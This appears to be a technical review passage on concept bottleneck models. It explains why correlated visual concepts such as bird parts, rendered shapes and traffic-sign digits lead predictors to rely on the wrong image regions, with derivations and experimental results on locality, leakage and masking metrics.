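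In a linear model, a mixture of the two features fits as well as either one alone. Suppose x₁ measures the redness of the wing and x₂ the stripes on the head, both exactly, and the two concepts share the same value c in every photograph, so that x₁ = x₂ = c. The predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ then equals (w₁ + w₂)c, which is correct whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only the wing, (0, 1) only the head, and (½, ½) both equally. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable because the data can't determine them. More photographs of the same kind don't help, because each gives the same condition on the weights.

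Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If both weights start at zero, they always receive the same adjustment and end at ½ each. This is the "minimum-norm" solution, meaning it has the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that fit. The predictor for "striped head" gets the same weights, so the two concepts have identical saliency maps, half on the wing and half on the head. A new bird with a red wing and a plain head would score 0.5 on both concepts.

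The split is even only if both signals are equally strong. If the head's signal is three times as strong, so that x₂ = 3c, the minimum-norm weights are 0.1 and 0.3. The head then contributes 90% of the score for "red wing" and the wing contributes 10%. The concept's name does not affect this split. The same problem occurs with the class-level playing cards of Furby and colleagues, where some cards always appeared together and their maps often highlighted the wrong card.

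In the linear model, one photograph of a red-winged bird with a plain head would determine both weights, because it requires w₁ = 1 and therefore w₂ = 0. A deep network could instead memorise that photograph as an exception. When the two concepts rarely differ, relying on the wrong feature increases the error only slightly. For exact measurements of two concepts with variance 1 and correlation r, a predictor of the wing concept that puts weight 1 − t on the wing and t on the head has a mean squared error of 2t²(1 − r). At r = 0.99, using only the head gives an error of 0.02, or 2% of the concept's variance.

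### Borrowing from a clearer neighbour

Real parts may be blurred, shaded or half hidden. A network then has a reason to use a neighbouring part even when the data could separate the two. Suppose the measurements are

x₁ = c₁ + n₁ and x₂ = c₂ + n₂,

where c₁ is "red wing" and c₂ is "striped head", now treated as graded values with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent of the concepts and of each other, with variances v₁ and v₂. The linear predictor of c₁ with the lowest mean squared error satisfies

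(1 + v₁)w₁ + r·w₂ = 1 and r·w₁ + (1 + v₂)w₂ = r,

which gives

w₁ = (1 + v₂ − r²)/D and w₂ = r·v₁/D, with D = (1 + v₁)(1 + v₂) − r².

The weight on the head grows with the correlation and with the noise in the wing. The table shows results for a noisy wing (v₁ = 1) and a clear head (v₂ = 0.1). The last two columns give the share of the variance in "red wing" that the predictor explains, first on data like the training data and then on data where the concepts are unrelated.

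| Correlation r | Weight on wing | Weight on head | Wing's share of the weight | Variance explained, same correlation | Variance explained, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 63% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 24% | 79% | −13% |

At r = 0.9, the best linear predictor of "red wing" puts three quarters of its weight on the head, so this weighting isn't a training failure. A predictor restricted to the wing would explain only 50% of the variance, so the one that uses the head would score better on ordinary test images. But once the correlation disappears, the predictor that uses the head does worse than always guessing the average.

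A concept's predictor relies less on correlated parts when its own part is easy to see. With the same noise and r = 0.9, the best predictor of "striped head" keeps 93% of its weight on the head. A part that is usually easy to see can therefore become a proxy for parts that are hard to see, while its own concepts remain well localised. This may be one reason why bird models use the head for tail and belly concepts but seldom the reverse.

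*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with equal noise in both features. At a correlation of 0.8, the best predictor had a weight of 0.81 on the attribute's own feature and 0.14 on the other. It explained 91.9% of the variance, which fell to 87.6% when the correlation disappeared. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but these results match the formula only if it is 0.1.) The drop was much smaller than in the table because both features had little noise.

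Experiments on finding concepts inside trained networks also suggest that moderate correlations do limited harm. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that linear probes identified concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 between pairs, and less well above that. One other method's performance stayed steady even at a correlation of 1, as its theory predicts.

### Weight penalties act like noise

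If the wing shows its colour perfectly, v₁ is zero and the head gets no weight at any correlation below 1. But this no longer holds under weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most networks are trained with. In the linear model, the penalty has the same effect as noise. Adding q(w₁² + w₂²) to the mean squared error, with two exact measurements, gives the weights above with v₁ = v₂ = q. Two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight, so at r = 0.9 and q = 0.1 the head gets 24% of the weight, even though the wing alone would predict the concept without error.

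Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a general version for linear regression with many features. One of their examples is a boat against a blue background. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. With enough data and no penalty, the expected covariance is zero. It rises as the penalty grows, and falls again only when the penalty is so large that all outputs shrink.

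They also prove that, with enough training data relative to the number of features, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where reliance on the background is still rising. Tuning the penalty for accuracy on ordinary test images therefore produces a model that relies partly on the background.

Removing the penalty doesn't help in very wide networks. Bombari and Mondelli show that a wide network with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves like a linear model with a positive penalty, even if its own penalty is zero. They also trained ordinary two-layer networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and these still relied on the colour or the background when the penalty was close to zero.

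### Predicting a concept entirely from other concepts

Raman and colleagues consider a more extreme case, a predictor that ignores the concept's own part. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another one, "white belly". It has s clues, each of which is a known concept with a particular value, such as "white throat" being present. When a clue occurs, it points to the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. Each clue occurs in at least a share β of the images. The theorem of Raman and colleagues then states that some predictor using only the known concepts has an error of at most

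α + (1 − β)^s.

The proof constructs this predictor, which checks the clues in a fixed order and gives the answer indicated by the first match. If no clue matches, it answers "absent". In the bound, α accounts for misleading clues and (1 − β)^s accounts for images without any clue. With α = 0.05, β = 0.4 and five clues, the bound is 0.05 + 0.6⁵, or about 0.13. With ten clues, it is about 0.06.

However, the proof has a gap because it relies on two conditions that are missing from the theorem. It multiplies the probabilities that the individual clues are absent, which is valid only if the clues occur independently. It also requires each clue to be as reliable when the earlier ones are absent as it is in general. Correlated concepts will often violate both conditions.

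The bound can fail. Suppose "white throat" and "white breast" always occur together, in 60% of images, and the belly is white in all of these. Then α = 0, β = 0.6 and s = 2, so the bound is 0.4² = 0.16. The other 40% of images have neither clue. If the belly is white in half of them, a predictor that uses only the throat and breast can only guess on these images, so its overall error is 0.20, which is above the bound. Without the two extra conditions, the construction guarantees an error of at most sα + p₀, where p₀ is the share of images without any clue. This bound is much weaker when there are many clues.

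If the clues are independent, the theorem adds little. Two independent clues that point to opposite answers will sometimes occur together, and then one must be wrong. The conditions rule this out if α is below β/2, as in the case with five clues, so all the clues must point to the same answer. Always giving that answer, without checking any clue, would meet the same bound.

If "white belly" and "white throat" have the same value in 95% of images, a model that identifies the throat correctly and gives the same answer for the belly will be wrong about the belly in only 5% of images.

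Both versions show only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. A predictor that uses the belly may also exist and have an even lower error. But training does sometimes find the non-local kind. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cross-concept shortcutting" for a joint CBM's tendency to classify a part as the variant that accompanied another part in training.

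### Networks learn the easier feature first

When several predictors fit the training data, the order in which a network learns features helps to determine which one it finds. Let S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ be the score for "red wing" before its conversion into a probability. On a photograph with a red wing, the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−S)), and its gradient with respect to the wing's weight is

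−x₁ / (1 + e^S).

At the start of training, S is 0, so the factor 1/(1 + e^S) is one half. If the network learns the head first, and the head alone raises S to 5, the factor drops to about 0.007. The wing's weight then grows about 75 times more slowly than at the start, although the wing is as informative as before.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It shows that when one feature is always present in the inputs and another only sometimes, the network learns the rarer feature more slowly. Similarly, bird photographs almost always show the head but often omit the tail.

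*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line separates the classes, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then separates them by the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't change this.

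The paper also proves that, in very wide networks with two classes and two features that share training examples, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. Its remedy, "spectral decoupling", penalises large output scores instead of large weights, which makes it harder for one feature to dominate. This suits a classifier that should use all the evidence, but a model that relied evenly on the wing and the head to predict a concept such as "red wing" would still break locality.

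*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to determine the class, but the networks used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle didn't change their predictions, and neither larger networks nor ensembles solved the problem. A CBM trained on these images with the concepts "zero" and "car" might well base both on the digit. The 2026 paper reports that networks can be made to use the vehicle too.

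Networks can also rely on a correlated feature more than the best predictor would. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) compared image classifiers with a Bayes-optimal classifier, which relies on each feature only as much as its reliability justifies. On pictures of birds against different backgrounds, the trained networks were more sensitive to the background than the optimal classifier was. The paper attributes this to the background's "availability", meaning how readily a network learns a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the class. The weights in the two-feature example may therefore understate how much a real network relies on an easily learned correlated feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut also becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the true label increases.

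More data can help if one concept sometimes appears without the other. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a more complex feature is worth using only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it adds in complexity. Every exception to a simple shortcut takes extra description, so with a large enough dataset the complex feature can give the shorter description overall. With perfect correlation there are no exceptions, and by this reasoning no amount of data would make a network switch to the complex feature.

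The order of learning can also be changed. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training a network on the harder feature first reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the difference in how strongly it represents the two features.

### When can the data determine the concepts?

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules, study a related problem called reasoning shortcuts. A model takes one when it predicts every label correctly from concepts that don't have their intended meaning. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a fixed rule then checks whether their sum is odd. The network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get every label right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, concludes that many tasks contain too little information for a model to learn the right concepts.

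*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extended this theory to models that, like CBMs, also learn the label predictor. This greatly increases the number of possible shortcuts. With digits from 0 to 4, the task has 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

They also prove a condition under which shortcuts are impossible. The theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the label predictor gains nothing by hedging between concept values. The condition concerns the ways of fitting the training data by assigning a definite concept value to every input and choosing a rule for the label. If all of them have the intended meaning, every model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts, apart from their order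 and the names of their values.

Most of this theory concerns models without concept labels. Bortolotti and colleagues note that labelling every concept rules out wrong concept values, but that the label predictor can still use either of two strongly correlated concepts. The guarantee covers only the values that the concept predictor outputs, not the pixels it uses. If red wings never occur without striped heads in training, the concept labels can't determine what the concept predictor will output for a bird that has only one of these features.

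Bortolotti and colleagues used pairs of digits to test the effect on labels. The training data contained every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one, which they kept for testing. The table gives the models' F1 scores (1 is perfect) for the label.

| Training information | Familiar combinations | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels and concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
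| Labels, concept labels and direct training of the label predictor on true concepts | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The network read each digit separately, so neither concept could depend on the other digit's pixels. The score of 0.40 therefore shows that a label predictor can fail on new combinations even when locality is built into the model.

Checking whether a task determines its concepts can be difficult. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) shows that ruling out every swap of two concept values isn't enough, because a rearrangement of three or more may still fit. The paper also proves that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

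Sometimes very little extra information is enough to separate concepts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) resolves the ambiguity between digits with a single labelled image of each, which works because each image shows only one digit. A labelled photograph of a bird with both a red wing and a striped head wouldn't separate those two concepts, because it shows both.

### Making concepts compete for features

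Researchers working on visual attributes described the problem years before CBMs got their present name. In *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) observed that attribute predictors tend to learn properties that merely accompany the attribute in the training images. To counter this, they trained all the predictors together and used outside knowledge about which attributes are related in meaning. Related attributes were encouraged to share features, while unrelated ones had to compete for them. These predictors generalised better to new categories than earlier methods did.

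When two concepts always occur together, competition rules out an even split, in which both use the wing and the head, but not a swap, in which each uses only the other's part. Competition could therefore produce two sharp saliency maps, each highlighting the wrong part. Competition is more promising when one concept sometimes occurs without the other, because the training loss then favours the right assignment.

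Forcing the predicted concepts to be statistically independent reduces accuracy when the true concepts are correlated. In Funke and colleagues' linear example, it cut the variance explained from 91.9% to 69.8% on data with the training correlation. They instead propose removing only the dependence that remains once the true value of a concept is known. In the same example, the prediction for each concept then used only that concept's feature, and the predictor explained 90.9% of the variance with or without the correlation.

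However, this condition still permits the swap when the two concepts are perfectly correlated, because once their shared value is known, only independent noise remains in the wing and head measurements, regardless of which concept uses which measurement. Ruling out the swap requires training images in which the two concepts have different values, or information about where each concept is.

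## What do controlled experiments with correlated concepts show?

Generated images let researchers choose how often two concepts occur together. In these experiments, a network with enough training images could usually tell two concepts apart up to a correlation of about 0.9. When the two always occurred together, it learned effectively a single detector and used it for both. Networks trained on unrelated concepts were also sensitive to irrelevant pixels, so correlation isn't the only cause of non-local predictions. However, finding a change that misled these networks often took a deliberate search.

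### Scenes with a chosen correlation

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, rendered scenes with two to four objects each. The concepts were six shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces). Size, colour and material varied at random. A full dataset had 10,000 images. The researchers trained only the concept predictor, a ResNet-18, so a label loss can't explain their results.

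The main experiment varied the correlation between torus and icosphere from 0 to 1 and left the other shapes uncorrelated. The networks were then tested on scenes with no correlated shapes. Accuracy stayed high for the torus at every correlation but fell for the icosphere once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, icosphere accuracy began to fall at lower correlations.

The small number of scenes with exactly one of the two shapes helps to explain this. If each shape appears in half of the scenes and the correlation is r, the share of such scenes is (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.9 that is 5%, or 500 scenes in 10,000. Confusing the two concepts increases the training loss only on these scenes, and about 100 of them remain with a fifth of the data. The icosphere also seems harder to learn than the torus, since accuracy on it was lower with little training data even without correlation.

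An ordinary test set hides the failure because it has the same correlation as the training data. At r = 0.89, a network could get the icosphere wrong in every scene that contains only one of the two shapes and still be right in 94.5% of all scenes. Heidemann and colleagues therefore proposed three other tests:

- **Concept removal** renders the scene again without the object and counts how often a correct "present" changes to "absent".
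- **The pointing game** checks whether the peak of a Guided Grad-CAM map falls on the object.
- **Split accuracy** compares images that show both or neither of two concepts with images that show only one.

All three tests indicated that a network trained with r = 0.89 and half of the data had not learned the icosphere properly, but ordinary test accuracy did not show this.

### One detector for two concepts

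Heidemann and colleagues also trained networks on all 15 pairs of shapes, with a correlation of 1 within each pair. The table shows some of the accuracies on uncorrelated scenes.

| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 142.6% |
| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% | 144.0% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | 144.9% |
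| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% | 144.5% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | 144.5% |

An accuracy of 43.1% is worse than guessing, but it is about what a network would score if it predicted an icosphere whenever a torus was present. If each test scene has two, three or four different shapes, equally often and chosen at random, then any two shapes are both present or both absent in 44% of scenes. The network would be right in those scenes and wrong in the rest.

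The sums suggest that the two outputs gave the same answer in every pair, not just this one. If they always agree, both can be right in the 44% of scenes where the two shapes are both present or both absent. In the other 56%, exactly one of them is right. The two accuracies then add up to

2 × 44% + 56% = 144%.

All 15 sums lie between 142.6% and 146.2%. This also affects how to interpret the pairs in which both accuracies fell. Heidemann and colleagues say the network partly learned both concepts in these cases, but a single detector that responds to either shape would score 72% on each, as would one that responds only when both are present. The network may therefore have learned one mixed concept instead of two partial ones.

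The shape with more distinctive features usually won. Cone and torus each kept an accuracy of at least 87% when paired with any of the other four shapes. When they were paired with each other, their accuracies fell to 67% and 78%.

### Separate networks and heavier weights

Accuracy also fell for some concepts outside the correlated pair. When cube and torus always appeared together, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 77.2%, although the cylinder was uncorrelated with both. Heidemann and colleagues suspected that cubes and cylinders normally share features inside the network, so a network that doesn't learn to recognise cubes would lack some of the features it needs for cylinders.

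Training a separate network for each concept largely removed this side effect. In the same dataset, accuracy for the cylinder rose to 98.3%. When cylinder and cone always appeared together, accuracy for the cube rose from 74.2% to 93.5%.

Separate networks didn't help with the correlated pair itself. When torus and icosphere always appeared together, the icosphere network scored 42.7% and seems to have become a torus detector, even though it was trained only on icosphere labels. Its reliance on the torus therefore can't come from sharing features with the torus output. It must come from the images and the way the network learns, as the theory of easily learned features would predict.

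The other remedy gives extra weight in the loss to images that show only one of the two concepts. Heidemann and colleagues tested it on separate networks.

| Concept | Correlated with | Correlation | Weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.88 | 12 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.89 | 12 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.94 | 14 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
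| Cube | Cone | 0.94 | 18 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

At a correlation of 0.88, about 6% of the images show only one of the two shapes. Weighting each of these images by 12 raises their share of the total weight to about 43%, close to what it would be without correlation. This removed more than half of the icosphere errors. At 0.94, only about 3% of the images show a single shape, and a higher weight can't make up for the lack of variety among them. At a correlation of 1 there are no such images, so the method has no effect.

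The weight is hard to choose in practice. The best value differed between datasets, and these accuracies come from uncorrelated test scenes, which are rarely available for real photographs. Heidemann and colleagues also tested only one correlated pair at a time. In CUB, many pairs overlap, so a photograph that separates one pair may strengthen the correlation in another.

### Birds without bills and signs without digits

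Heidemann and colleagues applied their split-accuracy test to CUB, where the most strongly correlated concept pairs include blue foreheads with blue crowns and yellow underparts with yellow bellies. Of the 5,095 pairs they tested, 119 had a correlation above 0.6. For these pairs, the networks were less accurate on photographs that showed only one of the two concepts. For negatively correlated pairs, they were less accurate on photographs that showed both or neither.

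This is evidence that networks use correlated concepts on real photographs too. But the test can miss this when the labels are class-level. A network that recognised every species by its head and then output that species' concept labels would predict the concepts correctly on both sets of photographs.

They also edited one CUB photograph to remove the bill. The networks still confidently predicted a black bill, a bill shorter than the head and an "all-purpose" bill shape. Two of these predictions remained confident even with the whole head removed, so the head can't have been the only evidence for those two concepts. The networks may have used the body, or predicted a common kind of bill when none was visible.

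The traffic signs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has about 50,000 images in 43 classes. Heidemann and colleagues gave each class a fixed set of concepts, chosen from 43 colours, shapes, digits and symbols. These concepts vary so little within the dataset that only 18 of the 903 possible pairs had enough images for the split-accuracy test. The results were in the same direction as those for CUB, but had wide margins of error.

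For the digits 1 and 2, which have a correlation of 0.64, two of the tests gave conflicting results. Split accuracy suggested a problem with the 2, because the networks recognised it less well on signs that had only one of the two digits. But when Heidemann and colleagues edited the digits out, removing the 1 barely changed either prediction, while removing the 2 lowered both. This suggests that the networks had not learned the 1. The effect of removing the 2 also varied a lot between training runs, so some networks may have used neither digit. They could have used the position of the other digits instead, since the only German speed limits with a 1 are 100 and 120, which have three digits. A test that compares two concepts at a time can't detect such a cue.

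### Three ways to change the rest of the image

Raman and colleagues test locality more directly by altering parts of an image that shouldn't matter for a concept and measuring how much the concept's score changes. Let gⱼ(x) be the score for concept j on image x, between 0 and 1, and let k be the number of concepts. Their three metrics differ in how they alter the image.

**Locality leakage** looks for the worst possible change outside the concept's local region:

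(1/k) · Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over every x′ that equals x inside the local region of concept j.

A locality leakage of 0 means that nothing outside the region can affect the score, and 1 means that changes outside it can reverse the score completely. Leakage usually means extra information in the concept scores, which this metric doesn't measure. Raman and colleagues found that the Oracle Impurity Score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 for networks whose locality leakage varied widely.

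**Locality intervention** uses the same formula, but x′ must be another image from the dataset in which concept j has the same true value, so the changes are realistic. If a triangle always looks the same, a local predictor would give the same output for it in both images. In photographs, two red wings can look quite different, so even a perfectly local predictor would score above 0 on this metric.

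**Locality masking** covers part of the image with a constant colour and produces two numbers. Relevant masking is the average change in a concept's score when the mask covers its own region. Irrelevant masking is the average change when the mask covers the region of another concept that doesn't overlap with it. With Mⱼ(x) for the image with region j covered, and Sⱼ for the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with region j, these are

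(1/k) · Σⱼ |gⱼ(Mⱼ(x)) − gⱼ(x)| and

(1/k) · Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) · Σ_{i in Sⱼ} |gⱼ(Mᵢ(x)) − gⱼ(x)|.

A local predictor should have a high value for relevant masking and a low one for irrelevant masking.

### Non-local predictions without correlation

Raman and colleagues measured leakage on their images of unrelated triangles and squares, each containing one, two, four or eight shapes. They trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers, all of which predicted every concept correctly. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the worst change, adjusting the pixels outside the local region step by step in the direction that moves the score most.

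The leakage was at least 0.4 for every network and dataset, and above 0.9 for all seven-layer networks. Adding noise to the images in training and testing didn't change the pattern. When Raman and colleagues penalised the distance between the altered and original images, leakage went down overall, but they could still find slightly altered images with a leakage near 1.

A linear example shows how a network can be both accurate and this easy to mislead. Suppose 10,000 pixels outside the local region, with values between 0 and 1, each have a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 in the concept's score before it is converted into a probability. If the pixels vary independently, their effects on an ordinary image mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. But someone who sets every pixel to its most harmful value can move the score by 5, enough to raise the probability from 0.08 to 0.92.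 The concept loss barely penalises such small weights, because they almost never cause a mistake in training.

Deeper networks generally leaked more, even when the networks had the same number of parameters or the same receptive field. In both cases the seven-layer networks still had a leakage of 1.0, so the paper attributes the increase to depth itself.

This doesn't seem to be a general rule. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, leakage didn't rise with depth. With 15 units per layer, it was 0.97 for one layer, 0.57 for two and 0.74 for three. These figures varied a lot between training runs, but they give no reason to expect shallower networks to be more local in general.

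Changes to training didn't solve the problem either:

- **Shorter training.** Networks trained for at least 30 passes through the data had perfect concept accuracy and a leakage of at least 0.9. Stopping earlier lowered both.
- **Weight decay.** A strong penalty reduced leakage to 0.5, but also reduced accuracy.
- **Adversarial training.** Adding misleading images to the training loss left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.
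- **A path around the bottleneck.** Connecting the input directly to the label predictor can reduce ordinary leakage, but it didn't reduce locality leakage.

### More combinations of concepts

Raman and colleagues measured the intervention metric on models trained with 25% to 100% of the original concept combinations. More combinations made the scores more stable. With half the combinations, the metric fell to 0.06 on the eight-shape images and to 0.14 on both CUB and COCO. This is consistent with the playing-card experiments, in which CBMs localised cards well only when trained on varied hands. It is also consistent with the paper's theorem about predicting one concept from others, though the theorem has gaps.

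The values for photographs are surprisingly low for a metric that takes a maximum. If a network confidently misses the bowl in just one COCO image, the maximum for "bowl" will be close to 1 for most of the other images that contain bowls. The reported figure of 0.14 therefore probably comes from a narrower search than the formula describes, and it's safer to rely on the trend than on the value.

Removing half of the combinations in the experiment also removed the images that showed them, so the networks with fewer combinations had less training data too. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. Its networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations of concepts, but their accuracy dropped by 60–80% on new ones. Four times as much data with the same combinations still left a large gap between familiar and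 new combinations, whereas a greater variety of combinations improved the results. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, though the paper tests accuracy rather than locality.

Ngo and colleagues tested new combinations of parts with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 classes has a unique combination of five parts, and each part comes in three to nine variants. They kept ten classes out of the training data, but every variant still appeared in other classes. On familiar classes, a joint CBM identified the variant of each part correctly 94–99% of the time. On new classes, it was correct for 81% of wings, 77% of eyes, 72% of beaks and only 26% of tails.

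In 75% of its errors, the CBM gave the variant that had most often accompanied one of the bird's other parts in training. Ngo and colleagues expected 60% by chance, because some variants are common. When they hid the other part, that variant became on average 5.5 percentage points less likely for the joint CBM and 4.8 points less likely for CEM. This is direct evidence that the models used one part to predict another, but it accounts for only some of the errors. Other parts that indicate the same familiar class were still visible.

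The effect was much clearer on photographs of traffic signs. In 84% of the cases where the joint CBM misclassified the pictogram on an unfamiliar type of sign, it predicted one that had appeared with the same kind of frame in training. Pictogram frequencies alone would give only 18%.

Breaking up the combinations artificially had a limited effect. Ngo and colleagues checked how often the predicted parts of a new bird matched the wrong class when they matched exactly one. For the joint CBM, this happened in 93% of cases. Training on birds with randomly erased parts left the figure unchanged, while training on birds with parts swapped in from other classes reduced it to 71%. It fell to 60% in another version, where the CBM learned only from visible parts and ignored any part that a separate network couldn't find in the image. Labels for parts that aren't visible are therefore another cause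 of the problem, as they are on CUB.

### Hiding the right region and the wrong one

On CUB, Raman and colleagues masked the pixels around a part's centre, out to 30% of the image width, except those closer to another part. On COCO, they masked the box around an object. They compared an ordinary CBM with CEM, a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) and a label-free CBM. ProbCBM represents each concept by a range of possible vectors to express uncertainty. The label-free CBM gets its concepts from language models and needs no concept labels.

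| Dataset | Model | Own region masked | Other region masked | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 | 1.1 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 1.1 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.049 | 1.5 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 1.2 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 3.0 |

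None of the models clearly distinguishes the right part of the bird from the wrong one. The type of mask doesn't explain this, because Raman and colleagues got similar results when they filled the masks with average pixel values instead of black, and masking the belly affected concepts for the back about as much as those for the belly. In another test, even large masks over the tail had little effect on confident predictions of its colour and shape.

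The paper's description of these results doesn't always match its table. It gives the difference between relevant and irrelevant masking on CUB as 4.7%, but the scores in the table differ by 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. The 4.7% may be a relative difference, since the rounded scores give 5–6% and the unrounded scores could just give 4.7%. The paper also says that ProbCBM has a larger gap than the ordinary CBM on COCO, which is true of the ratio but not of the difference. It describes a masking score of 15% as a 15% loss in accuracy, although the metric measures the change in the concept score. A concept score that falls from 0.95 to 0.80 has changed by 0.15, but the prediction is still "present".

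### Does a small change mean that a model is local?

Raman and colleagues recommend CEM and ProbCBM as designs that may reduce locality problems, partly because both had lower leakage than the ordinary CBM on the simple shapes. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the low masking scores on CUB differently. They argue that if hiding the tail hardly changes the score for "striped tail", the score is insensitive to the tail. They found the same insensitivity when they blurred parts of the bird instead.

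The second reading fits the masking scores better. A predictor that ignored the image and always answered 0.5 would get 0 on all three metrics, so a low value alone isn't evidence of locality. Raman and colleagues' own criterion also requires a large change when the mask covers the right region, and CEM's change on CUB was only 0.035. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses a similar deletion test and interprets it as Saralajew and colleagues do.

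The result for ProbCBM on COCO is less clear. Its score changed three times as much when the mask covered the right object as when it covered another one, the best ratio in the table. But masking the right object changed the score by only 0.024, so its prediction stayed mostly the same.

The results on the simple shapes make the disagreement sharper. All three models predicted every concept correctly.

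| Model | Locality leakage | Own shape masked | Other shape masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |

The ordinary CBM has the worst leakage but by far the best masking results. In fact, 0.500 is what a perfectly local predictor would score. Suppose squares and triangles are equally common and the model gives "square" a score of exactly 1 or 0. With the shape hidden, the other shapes provide no information about it, so the model can only give some score v that doesn't depend on the answer. The average change is then

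½ · (1 − v) + ½ · v = ½,

whatever v is. CEM's score for a shape, by contrast, changed almost as much when the mask covered a different shape. (The table's caption says that the paper doesn't evaluate masking on these images, although the table lists the values, so they need some caution.)

Leakage and masking evidently measure different weaknesses. The shapes were independent in the seven-layer CBM's training images, so one shape didn't help it predict another, and hiding another shape hardly affected it. It still responded to a carefully chosen pattern of irrelevant pixels. The torus and icosphere networks failed even on ordinary scenes with a torus and no icosphere. Varied combinations of concepts can prevent the failure on ordinary scenes, but they don't remove the sensitivity to chosen pixels, which Raman and colleagues found in networks trained on images without correlated concepts.

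## Does it matter where a correct concept prediction gets its evidence?

The source of the evidence matters most when someone uses the concept to check or correct the model. A CBM can identify a bird correctly even if it inferred "curved beak" from the plumage, and on ordinary photographs the concept will usually be right too. But the user can't rely on the concept to describe the beak itself, and correcting the concept can make the species prediction worse. Evidence from outside the named part isn't always a fault, though, and requiring models to use only that part would rule out some sensible ones.

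### What a correction means to the label predictor

Someone who reads "curved beak: present" will normally assume it describes the beak in the photograph. Raman and colleagues argue that a concept predicted from other features can't explain a label, because it doesn't show what the model based its decision on. In their example, a model that detects a fruit bowl and outputs "red fruit" gives a misleading explanation even when the fruit is red.

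Saralajew and colleagues make a related argument about interventions. A label predictor trained on predicted concepts learns what those scores indicate in practice, even if their names suggest something else. If the "curved beak" score follows the species, the label predictor learns to treat it as strong evidence about the species. A user who corrects the score after looking at the beak provides much weaker evidence about the species, but the label predictor gives it the same weight.

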